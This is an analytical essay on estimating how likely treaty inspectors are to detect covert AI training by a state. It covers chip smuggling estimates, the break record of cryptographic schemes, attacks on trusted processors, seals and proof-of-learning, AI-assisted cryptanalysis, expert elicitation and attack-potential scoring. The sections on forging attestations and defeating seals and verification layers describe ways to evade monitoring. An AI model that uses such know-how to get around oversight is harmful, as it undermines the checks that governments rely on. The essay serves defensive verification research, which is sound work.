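A lack of evidence about AI hardware has already proved misleading. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to an opinion article in CyberScoop. Prosecutors have since charged six men with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, had warned that a lack of detailed data didn't prove an absence of smuggling. Chip companies were well placed to collect the data but had little legal incentive to, and the responsible US agency had little spare capacity, with only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

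Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) adds up the cases alleged in indictments and press reports, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It estimates the true total at 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The documented amount is therefore about 45% of the estimated total, with a range of 19% to roughly 100% across the interval.

Reading 45% as a detection probability would be a mistake. One half of the model uses an assumed detection rate to scale up the documented cases, with a median of 25% and a 90% range from 10% to 80%. Epoch AI chose that rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, so a detection rate calculated from the model's total would partly reproduce the assumption. The other half is more independent, because it multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Its median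 is 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the first half, but its range is even wider.

The documented amount is also uncertain. Most of the allegations are unproven, some of the chips may never have reached China, and the amount excludes attempts known to have failed. Two alleged operations make up about nine tenths of the amount, so the ratio could have been very different if investigators had missed one of them.

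Smuggling also differs from treaty cheating in ways that could raise or lower the figure. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise and journalists can call them, whereas a state hiding a training run doesn't need customers. On the other hand, an agreement could give inspectors access that American export officers don't have in China. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments, which raises the share detected but comes too late to stop those chips from being used.

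Customs records can reveal signs of smuggling even when nobody is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to an analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

### More informative observations

The best evidence about a layer comes from violations known to someone other than the inspectors. The simplest way to get this evidence is to stage a violation without telling the inspectors. The table shows how much different results would shift an analyst's odds between the strong and weak layers, starting from even odds.

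| Observation | Probability if p = 0.9 | Probability if p = 0.3 | New probability that the layer is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clean years, cheating in 2% of years | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| One planted violation, caught | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| One planted violation, missed | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Three planted violations, all caught | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

An analyst learns more about detection probability from one planted violation than from decades of clean reports, because the analyst knows there was something to find. A planted violation has the same limits as any exercise, since a real cheater may hide things better. The two governments would also need a way to stop a state caught cheating from claiming that the violation was planted. They could require whoever plants one to give a sealed description to a third party beforehand.

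A confirmed alarm proves that the layer can catch at least one real violation. If the state would have cheated equally often under either layer, the alarm favours the strong layer by three to one, just as a caught plant does. But the alarm also proves that the state was not deterred, perhaps because it had found a weakness and expected to escape detection. If the state would cheat three times as often under the weak layer, a confirmed alarm is equally likely under both and doesn't help inspectors tell which one they have.

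Defectors can reveal what inspectors missed, how long it went on and how the state hid it. A miss that a defector discloses counts against a layer as heavily as a missed test violation planted by the evaluators, if the layer could have been expected to catch that kind of violation. Analysts should also count the violations that were caught, because defectors have little reason to come forward with what inspectors already know.

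A sudden increase in scrutiny can help estimate how many violations routine monitoring misses. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, investigators looked much harder at its former clients and exposed frauds that were already under way. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used this episode to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The true share may be even lower, because the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds too. Inspectors could run a similar test by searching a few randomly chosen data centres far more thoroughly than usual, then checking how many of the violations they found had already shown up in routine monitoring.

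## How quickly have new security and verification schemes been broken?

Analysts can use the record of older security schemes to make a starting estimate of how long an unused verification layer will last before someone finds a way around it. They can then raise or lower that estimate based on trials of the layer itself.

The record has to include schemes that have not been broken. Researchers publish attacks that work and seldom publish those that fail, so a list of famous breaks would make every scheme look certain to fail. The most useful evidence comes from competitions, because the organisers list every entry before anyone knows which ones will be broken.

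### Sixty-nine candidates for a standard

In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published 69 candidate schemes for encryption and digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted how many had been broken by November 2023. He classed a scheme as broken if published attacks made its smallest version easier to defeat than AES-128, the established cipher NIST had set as the minimum standard.

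By that test, researchers had broken 33 of the 69 schemes, or 48%. They broke 21 in roughly the first year, before NIST chose its second-round candidates in January 2019, and 12 more in the nearly five years after that. Twenty of the 33 attacks were fast enough to carry out, while the other 13 count as breaks based on estimates of the computing resources they would need. None of the 33 relied on a quantum computer, the threat the competition was meant to address.

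Two of the late failures had looked especially solid. Rainbow, a signature scheme, lasted until 2022, when a researcher showed that a standard laptop could recover a secret key in 53 hours on average. Later that year, two teams independently broke SIKE, an encryption scheme that NIST had advanced to the fourth round a few weeks earlier. One attack took about ten minutes on a single processor core, and a follow-up took 11 seconds against a larger version. Both schemes had been open to public attack for more than four years, so researchers can need years to find even an attack that runs in minutes.

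The other 36 candidates were unbroken in 2023. They include the schemes that became NIST's ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that both standards were still unbroken in December 2026. ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare.

The risk of a break was much higher at the start. About 30% of the candidates failed in the first year, but the remaining 48 failed at only about 6% a year. Bernstein cites a similar earlier estimate from the competition that produced AES, in which about a third of the 15 entries were publicly broken within 12 months. A newly published AI verification layer is in its first year, so the higher rate is the fairer starting point.

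### Proving that a model was trained as claimed

Proof-of-learning is closer to AI verification. A developer saves intermediate versions of a model during training, along with the data used to reach each one, and a checker re-runs some of the steps. Its inventors argued in 2021 that faking such a record would take at least as much work as doing the training. Baker and colleagues include the method in their sensor layer.

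Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) refuted the claim the same year. Their August 2021 paper, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced valid proofs with much less work than honest training takes. A year later, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), including Jia, who had led the original proposal, found further weaknesses. Their paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better mathematical understanding of training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness against cheating as a problem for future work.

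One broken proposal is too little evidence to estimate a rate, but it shows how an argument that cheating takes too many resources can fail. The inventors had shown that the ways of cheating they tried took a lot of resources, and someone else then found one that took fewer.

### Trusted processors

Attestation usually depends on a trusted processor, which runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three physical attacks on such processors: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

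The WireTap attack defeated Intel's older system, SGX. Researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. They could then forge attestations that Intel's own checking software accepted. Four weeks later, TEE.fail extended the attack to newer machines at the same cost.

TEE.fail matters more for AI because it also broke attestation by GPUs. Nvidia's scheme depends on the main processor in the same machine being trustworthy, and SecurityWeek reports that the attack worked against the latest systems from both Intel and AMD. Nvidia began shipping GPUs with this feature in 2023, about two years before it was broken. Inspectors who relied on it could have received a valid signature from a machine that was doing something other than what the signature attested.

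WireTap's discoverers advised networks not to let just anyone run a trusted machine. Inspectors can't follow that advice, because the inspected state, which they distrust, owns the machines. They could instead lock the machines in tamper-proof enclosures, but Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to design these. Detection would then depend partly on the enclosure and its seals.

### Seals

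A tamper-indicating seal is meant to show that someone has opened a door or container, not to keep them out. Nuclear inspectors have relied on seals for decades. Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne, spent years trying to open seals and restore them without leaving signs an inspector would notice.

In one set of results covering 244 types of seal, one person could typically defeat a seal in under a minute with simple tools costing a few dollars. Devising the attack usually took minutes or hours. Expensive high-technology seals were often no harder to beat than cheap ones.

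Johnston's team also found that inspectors could catch many of these attacks if they knew what to look for. A seal's detection probability therefore depends heavily on the inspector's training, so testing the seal alone isn't enough to estimate it.

| Class | Schemes | Broken | Time to the first break | Cost of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST candidates, 2017 | 69 | 33 by November 2023 | Within the same year; over four years for Rainbow and SIKE | From seconds of computing to more than anyone could afford |
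| Proof-of-learning, 2021 | 1 | 1 | Months | Much less than honest training |
| Trusted processors (Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP) | 3 | 3 | About two years for the GPU attestation that relies on them | Under $1,000 |
| Seals | 244 | 244 | Usually minutes or hours of a tester's work | A few dollars |
| AES, 2001 | 1 | 0 | None in 25 years | – |

Only the NIST row can give a fair break rate over time, because the way schemes were selected biases the other rows. Proof-of-learning and the trusted processors are in the table partly because their failures became well known, and reviewers chose which machine-learning defences to re-test. AES has the opposite bias, since NIST picked it as the best of 15 candidates.

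The classes are also relevant to different parts of a verification scheme: seals to enclosures, and trusted processors to attestation. None is relevant to whistleblowers or interviews.

### Counting the schemes that are still unbroken

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics for records like these. Medical researchers use it when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, so they know how long those patients have lived so far but not how long they will live. These observations are called "censored". An unbroken scheme is also censored, so we should add its years of exposure to the total without counting it as a permanent success.

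If the risk of a break is constant, the estimated rate is the number of breaks divided by the total years of exposure, and the chance that a scheme is still intact after t years is

S(t) = e^(−rate × t).

In a hypothetical class of ten schemes, researchers broke six after an average of two years each, which makes 12 scheme-years. The other four have each lasted 4.5 years so far, which adds 18. Six breaks in 30 scheme-years give a rate of 0.2 a year. At that rate, the chance that a scheme is intact after five years is e^(−1), or 37%.

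Ignoring the schemes that survived would mean dividing six breaks by 12 years, which gives a rate of 0.5 a year and an estimate that only 8% of schemes are intact after five years. Treating the survivors as permanent successes would imply that 40% of schemes are never broken. That is close to the 37% expected to be intact after five years at a constant rate of 0.2 a year, but at that rate only 14% are intact after ten years.

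Now suppose that a layer from this class has a detection probability of 0.95 while it is intact and 0.1 once the inspected state has a way around it. The expected detection probability after five years is

0.37 × 0.95 + 0.63 × 0.1 = 0.41.

A laboratory test of the intact layer would have given a detection probability of 0.95. The 0.41 estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only six breaks. The exact 95% interval for the break rate is 0.07 to 0.44 a year, which puts the expected detection probability between 0.20 and 0.69. Using the record of the NIST candidates, 52% of which were intact after nearly six years, the expected detection probability would be 0.54.

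The calculation also assumes that nobody repairs the layer. If inspectors hear of each break and fix it within six months, the layer is broken only about 9% of the time and the long-run average detection probability is 0.87. If the repair means replacing chips and takes three years, the average is 0.63. These averages don't apply to a state that waits to cheat until it has found a break itself and kept it secret, because the detection probability is then 0.1.

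### Schemes that few people have attacked

The number of years a scheme has gone unbroken is a poor measure of how well it has been tested, since a scheme that nobody studies can stay unbroken indefinitely. Suppose two schemes are equally weak, and skilled analysts break each at a rate of 0.1 per analyst-year. If four analysts work full time on the first scheme, it has a 14% chance of lasting five years. If the second gets only a tenth of one analyst's time, its chance is 95%. A state that put 20 analysts on the second scheme would still have an 86% chance of breaking it within a year.

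The NIST record may show this effect. Of the 48 candidates unbroken after the first round, NIST kept 28 and dropped 20. By late 2023, researchers had broken ten of those it kept (36%) and two of those it dropped (10%). Bernstein calculates that a random choice would have done this badly less than 1% of the time.

He offers two explanations, which could both be true. NIST may have favoured fast schemes, and fast schemes may be less secure. Or its choice may have drawn attackers to the schemes it kept, leaving flaws in the others undiscovered. The 1% figure also assumes that breaks are independent, which they weren't, since a single paper accounted for four of the ten. The 12 later breaks came from only seven discoveries.

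*Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that AI models found a previously unknown error in the published security proof of KINDI, one of the dropped candidates. This is a small piece of evidence for the second explanation. An error in a proof isn't an attack, but human reviewers had apparently missed this one for years.

Most AI verification layers are in KINDI's position or worse, because hardly anyone has had a reason to attack them. That would change once a treaty depended on them. Analysts should therefore measure a layer's exposure in hours of skilled attack, and treat one that has gone unattacked for three years as almost new.

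### Does AI shorten the time to a break?

If weak schemes stay unbroken because too few people examine them, AI should lead to them being broken sooner, as it did for at least one scheme in 2026. In July 2023, NIST accepted 40 candidates for a second competition, which covered only signatures. Nine of them, including a scheme called HAWK, reached the third round in May 2026 (NIST, 2026).

Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found a much better attack on HAWK, which two years of expert review had missed. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher directing the model was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the number of operations needed to recover a key from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million.

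Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the lost security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and its designers withdrew it in July, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026).

The attack needed no new mathematics. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) attributes it to a more thorough use of familiar tools, and adds that too few people have studied public-key schemes for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. Cheap analysis that runs continuously can fill that kind of gap. Doubling the break rate in the hypothetical class above, from 0.2 to 0.4 a year, would cut the expected detection probability after five years from 0.41 to 0.21.

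AI has made less difference to schemes that experts had already studied closely. The same model sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened form uses seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack is still far from practical, and the full cipher remains unbroken.

Schemes already in use have proved vulnerable too. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, but said that the flaws had always been there and that NIST's new quantum-resistant standards don't have them. They had found the flaws in "recent months" and told the US government first.

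Public records of breaks therefore lag behind discovery, by months in this case and perhaps by years when the discoverer is a state. Until December, any survival table would have listed the affected schemes as unbroken. Such a flaw could also be a common-cause failure for a treaty, since attestations, location checks and committed records may all use the same signatures. Martin quotes an expert panel that recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't break them all.

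The main argument against this pessimism is that designers can use the same models to test a scheme before anyone depends on it. HAWK was only a candidate standard, and Anthropic argues that AI review will make future standards stronger. AI can also add to the evidence that a scheme is sound. In November, Anthropic released four papers on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Three supported the schemes' security, and the fourth described a quantum attack that would require too many resources ever to run.

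How much early review helps depends on whether the reviewers or the inspected state have better AI models. Suppose a layer has a 60% chance of containing a serious flaw, and review before deployment has an 80% chance of finding and removing it. Review then lowers the chance that a flaw remains from 60% to 12%. If the state finds any flaw that remains, the expected detection probability rises from 0.44 to 0.85. If the state has a stronger model than the reviewers, or gets one later, the 12% is too low because it covers only flaws that the reviewers' model could find. Inspectors would have to repeat the review with each new generation of models and be able to fix the flaws they found.

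People also have to check the results. Claude took about a week to devise its AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it worked. Inspectors could face a long queue of reported flaws without knowing which were real, while a state with its own copy of the equipment could try each one.

All of this evidence concerns mathematics and software. AI may speed up physical attacks less, because someone still has to open a seal or attach a probe to a server by hand. In that case, it would also speed up physical testing less. Seals and trusted processors were already cheap to defeat without AI.

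## How can experts be asked for a detection probability?

For a verification layer such as a whistleblower programme, the detection probability has to come mostly from the judgement of people who know about whistleblowers, secret projects and the state in question. The break rates of ciphers and seals don't apply to such a programme, and a red team can't stage a convincing trial of it, because an actor playing an engineer risks nothing by talking.

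Expert elicitation is a structured way of obtaining and combining experts' probabilities. It is designed to limit two problems that make simply asking experts unreliable. When experts give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, the answer usually falls outside it far more than 10% of the time. In meetings, they also tend to move towards the view of whoever speaks first or has the highest rank.

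### From question to estimate

Suppose inspectors want a detection probability for a programme that rewards and protects people who report forbidden training. They first define the violation as a state training one undeclared model above the agreed limit, in a hidden data centre, over six months. They assume the state knows about the programme, vets its own staff and chooses how many to employ. The programme succeeds if a report reaches the inspectors before the run ends and is specific enough to justify demanding a visit. The question should be clear enough that someone who knew everything that happened could answer yes or no without asking what it meant, unlike "Would whistleblowers work?"

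The experts should also assume that the state has already decided to cheat. Otherwise they may picture an average project, but a state that decides to cheat probably has good reason to trust its staff.

Next, the organisers give all the experts the same evidence. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, did this for a workshop on whether the American government would lead a project to build advanced AI. They showed six professional forecasters and five policy experts how earlier technologies, including the computer and the atomic bomb, had been developed. The choice of cases can affect the answers. For example, the Manhattan Project would suggest that a huge workforce can keep a secret from the public, although Soviet intelligence had sources inside the project.

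Each expert then writes down an estimate alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values before a best guess. Asking for the extremes first makes experts less likely to settle on one number and add a narrow margin on either side. Suppose a lawyer who represents whistleblowers answers 0.9, an AI engineer 0.6 and a historian of secret weapons programmes 0.2.

When experts give different probabilities, the facilitator should find out why. Baker and colleagues write that the effectiveness of a whistleblower programme depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, so the facilitator can ask about each separately. If 300 people work on the run and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 78%. With 50 people, it is 22%. Two experts who answer 0.8 and 0.2 may therefore agree about loyalty and disagree only about how many people the work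 requires, a question that is much easier to research.

Finally, the experts revise their estimates in private and the organisers combine them. Nobody should have to move their estimate towards the group's, because an expert who still disagrees after hearing the arguments gives the inspectors useful information.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. In an early experiment, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cripple American arms production. The experts answered written questions over several rounds and received anonymous feedback, so rank and eloquence had little influence. Their first answers differed by a factor of 100 and their last by a factor of about two. Nobody ever learned the right answer, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the estimates became more accurate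 or only closer together.

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first make private judgements, then discuss them as a group with a facilitator and agree on a single probability distribution. They try to describe what a rational, impartial observer would think after listening to the discussion, so the distribution doesn't have to match what any of them personally believes.

The workshop on government-led AI used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then privately estimate again. The organisers average the final answers. The walk-through above mostly follows this protocol.

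Cooke's classical model is the only one of the four methods that tests the experts. They answer questions whose answers the organisers already know, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight.

| Procedure | How the experts interact | Source of the final figure | Main drawback for a verification layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written rounds | Median or average of the last round | Answers can converge without new evidence |
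| SHELF | Meeting with a facilitator | A distribution the group agrees on | Agreement can hide a justified minority view |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private rounds | Usually an equal-weight average | Good and bad judges count equally |
| Cooke's model | Experts usually answer alone | Average weighted by test results | Needs suitable test questions |

Organisers can mix these procedures, for example by using IDEA to collect the estimates and Cooke's model to weight them. For an untested layer, IDEA is probably the best starting point because it keeps each expert's own answers, which analysts need to combine several layers correctly.

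### How Cooke's model scores experts

For each test question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She should see a 5% chance that the true value is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. These figures divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values over many questions.

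The model compares these expected shares, pᵢ, with the shares the expert actually achieved, sᵢ. The mismatch is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where an empty bin adds nothing. With N questions, the calibration score is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I(s, p). In plain terms, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

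Suppose ten true values fall into one expert's four bins as 1, 4, 5 and 0, which gives her a calibration score of 0.68. For another expert, the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of the ten values lie outside a range that should have contained nine, so his score is only 0.002.

The model also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow compared with the full range of plausible answers. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness, and is zero if calibration is below a cut-off. Informativeness usually varies by a factor of a few across a panel, while calibration can vary by a factor of hundreds, as it does here. An expert therefore can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

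The weights can change the result substantially. If only the historian passed the cut-off, the panel's detection probability for the whistleblower programme would be 0.2, compared with 0.57 if all three experts had equal weight.

### Do the weights help on new questions?

A fair check of the weights has to use questions that played no part in setting them. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports such a check on 33 professional studies. Colson and Cooke repeatedly set the weights using 80% of a study's test questions and scored the combined answer on the other 20%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

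That is good evidence that the test questions measure something real, but the score was again calibration multiplied by informativeness. Equal weights were better calibrated on the new questions, and performance weights scored higher only because their answers were about twice as informative. For a treaty, the extra informativeness may not be worth the poorer calibration, since governments could rely on a narrow range that turns out to be wrong.

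Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, had earlier left out one question at a time and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke objected that this check is biased against such weights. Leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises her weight when the panel is scored on that question. Colson and Cooke left out more questions at a time, which reduces this problem but leaves fewer questions for setting the weights.

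Luck is also a problem when there are only ten or so questions. Even a perfectly calibrated expert's score is roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts are equally informative, there is about a one in three chance that their weights differ by more than a factor of three, and about a one in ten chance that they differ by more than a factor of ten.

### Finding test questions

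Some of the trials already described could supply test questions. Organisers could ask how many of the 187 tampered laboratory operations the inspectors caught in the 1967 warhead exercise, or how many of NIST's 69 encryption and signature candidates researchers had broken by November 2023. Few experts will know the first answer, but cryptographers may well remember the second, which would make that question useless for measuring their calibration.

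Questions about unpublished results would be better. A laboratory that evaluates secure hardware could ask the panel to predict how many of its next 20 products will survive testing. An agency that runs undercover inspections could ask for the detection rate in a round it has finished but not released. Developers of power monitors could ask for the lowest detection rate their next red team will achieve. A common minimum is about ten such questions, which should cover both people and machines if the panel has to judge both.

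It is unclear whether experts who do well on test questions would also estimate detection probabilities well for a treaty. Colson and Cooke showed that performance on some test questions predicts performance on others in the same study. But a hardware evaluator who knows how often secure chips fail may know nothing about how a particular state watches its engineers.

The available answers are also a biased sample. They come from exercises whose organisers knew about every evasion, or from real evasions that somebody discovered. An expert could be well calibrated on all of them and still be badly wrong about evasions that states have kept secret.

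Test questions are better for identifying badly overconfident experts than for choosing the best one. A reasonable compromise is to exclude experts who clearly fail and weight the others equally, while publishing every answer so that readers can try other weights.

### Averaging the answers

The simplest way to combine the lawyer's 0.9, the engineer's 0.6 and the historian's 0.2 is to take their average, which is 0.57. Another way is to take the geometric mean of their odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so the three answers become 9, 1.5 and 0.25. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product, 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.60.

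The two rules nearly agree here but can differ a lot when one expert is almost certain. If the lawyer's answer rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the average increases only from 0.57 to 0.60, while the odds pool increases from 0.60 to 0.88. The larger increase can be right if the lawyer has strong evidence the others lack. But experts are often overconfident, and a panel may include people who helped design the layer, so the plain average is safer.

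The order of the calculations matters more than the choice of rule when there are several layers. Suppose that the three experts also consider interviews and national intelligence and give the same answers as they did for whistleblowers. Analysts could average the answers for each layer first, which gives 0.57 three times, and then combine the layers:

1 − (1 − 0.57)³ = 0.92.

They could instead combine the layers within each expert's view and then average the results. The lawyer's view gives 0.999, the engineer's 0.936 and the historian's 0.488, which average to 0.81.

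| Number of identical layers | Average the experts first | Combine each expert's layers first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The gap arises because the layers share a source of uncertainty. The historian may think that all three are weak because a determined state can find a small, loyal team. If she is right about whistleblowers, she is probably right about interviews and intelligence too. Averaging first ignores this connection. It assumes that which expert is right about one layer is independent of which is right about the others, and so makes it seem likely that one layer will make up for another.

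The difference between 0.92 and 0.81 is large enough to affect deterrence. A detection probability of 0.92 deters a state whose gain from cheating is up to about 11 times its loss if caught, but at 0.81 that limit falls to about four times. The historian's estimate accounts for nearly nine tenths of the 0.19 chance of escape. To raise the combined estimate from 0.81 to 0.92, analysts would have to cut her weight from a third to a tenth and divide the rest equally among the other experts.

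Averaging first would be correct if the experts' doubts about each layer were unrelated. For example, one expert might suspect a flaw in a particular chip and another a flaw in a particular network tap, with neither flaw making the other more likely. Organisers can check whether the doubts are related by asking, "If you learned that no whistleblower had come forward, what detection probability would you now give for interviews?" An expert whose answer drops sharply thinks the layers share a weakness. In that case even 0.81 may be too high, because it was calculated as if each expert considered the layers independent.

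Organisers should therefore ask the same panel about all the layers whenever possible. If separate specialist panels judge each layer and publish only averages, nobody can calculate the last column of the table.

### What has been estimated for AI

Nobody seems to have published a structured elicitation of the detection probability for any AI verification layer. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and reviewed the literature for their study of the six layers, but they compared the layers in words rather than probabilities. Anderson-Samways and Delaney showed in a workshop that a panel can apply IDEA to a closely related subject, but they asked who would build advanced AI rather than whether inspectors would detect it.

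AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, comes closest to giving a numerical estimate. Written by six people, it recommends a deal between the United States and China to slow the development of superintelligence, and describes how the deal might work if agreed in 2029. A supplement on covert projects estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China runs a competent diversion effort starting a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan competently. The range is an 80% interval, so the estimate allows a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

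The method starts from the world's stock of chips and subtracts those that inspectors should be able to locate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a lay account by a minor contributor to the plan, says that most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. According to the account, 1.5% of existing chips would remain hidden. That is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it should not be read as the project's central estimate. If the uncertainty is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range is about 0.4%.

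In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range equals 200,000 to 2.8 million of them. The scenario's covert project has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total.

The whistleblower panel estimated the chance of detecting a given violation, whereas the AI Futures Project estimated how large a violation could be without leaving unambiguous evidence. To convert the project's range into rough detection probabilities, one can assume that this limit follows a lognormal distribution, which is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, and calculate the probability that a given diversion would exceed it.

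| Share of world computing power diverted | H100-equivalents | Implied chance of unambiguous detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 400,000 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 1 million | 61% |
| 1% | 2 million | 83% |

The conversion assumes that detection limits the diversion. If China couldn't obtain more chips for some other reason, such as a shortage of suppliers, the true detection probabilities would be lower than these. On the other hand, "unambiguous" is a high threshold for an alarm, and the United States might become suspicious much sooner. The estimate also covers all detection methods together, so we can't derive a figure for any one layer from it.

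Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A*, a list of research questions published the day after the plan, that many of the team had "different intuitions" about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. Larsen doesn't say who thought what. An 80% interval from six people could mean that all six are unsure, or that some confidently expect a tiny covert project and others a large one. The difference matters when analysts combine the estimate with others, as the lawyer and the historian showed. Publishing six separate ranges would be an easy improvement.

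Larsen also gives an estimate that affects how long inspectors have to find a covert project. Cutting the computing power for AI research by a factor of ten would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. In the scenario, about half the world's chips go to AI research, roughly 200 times as many as the covert project has. If the same slowdown applied to each further factor of ten, the covert project would progress about 60 times more slowly, or between 18 and 120 times using the ends of the interval, so inspectors might have many years or comparatively few. Larsen attributes most of the uncertainty to the current rate of software progress, which is unrelated to sensors or informants.

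Chip smuggling offers a partial check on how many chips a state could divert. Epoch AI's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents falls within the range implied by the scenario, and its median would be about a third of China's total computing power. But smugglers reached that amount by the end of 2025, when the world had far fewer chips than the scenario assumes for 2029, so it was a larger share of the world's stock than it would be in 2029. The deal would also add joint control of chip factories and much wider access to sites inside China than American export officers have had. A panel asked to improve on the 0.1% to 1.4% estimate should see the smuggling figures in its briefing, and each expert should say how much of the difference those extra powers would explain.

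## Can a layer be graded by the effort needed to defeat it?

Laboratories that certify the chips in bank cards and passports estimate how much effort it would take to break them, rather than the probability that someone will. Inspectors could grade a verification layer the same way, using either a points score or a sum of money.

### Attack potential

The points score comes from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the manual for an international standard that governments use to certify security products. A laboratory lists possible attacks on a product and tests them where necessary. It scores each attack on five factors and adds up the points. The total, called the attack potential, measures the effort the attack requires.

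| Factor | Lowest score | Intermediate scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 (a day or less) | 4 (one month), 10 (three months) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 3 (proficient), 6 (expert) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 3 (restricted), 7 (sensitive) | 11 (critical) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) | 1 (easy), 4 (moderate) | 10 (difficult) |
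| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 4 (specialised), 7 (bespoke) | 9 (several bespoke kinds) |

The window of opportunity measures how much access to the product an attacker needs. An attack that needs long access scores higher because someone may notice the attacker. If the attacker can't get enough access, the manual treats the attack as impossible in that setting.

The lowest-scoring attack that works determines the product's grade. There are five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

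| Score of the easiest working attack | Effort required | Highest level the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

Evaluators also have to search harder for flaws at the higher levels. For the first two levels, they need to know only about widely publicised flaws. From the third level up, they search conference papers and theses, and for the top two they work through the design documents according to a plan.

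The points are a convention, and the manual describes them as "not mathematically proven". An attack that scores 20 isn't twice as hard as one that scores 10, and neither score implies a probability of success. The manual also warns that one flaw can make another easier to exploit, so a product with several flaws may be weak even if each flaw looks hard to exploit on its own.

### The smart-card tables

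Different kinds of product have their own tables. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes the one for smart cards in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The table adds scores for two phases of each attack. Identification is devising the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation is repeating it on another card with the first attacker's instructions. The bands are higher because the two scores are added, and the top band starts at 31 points.

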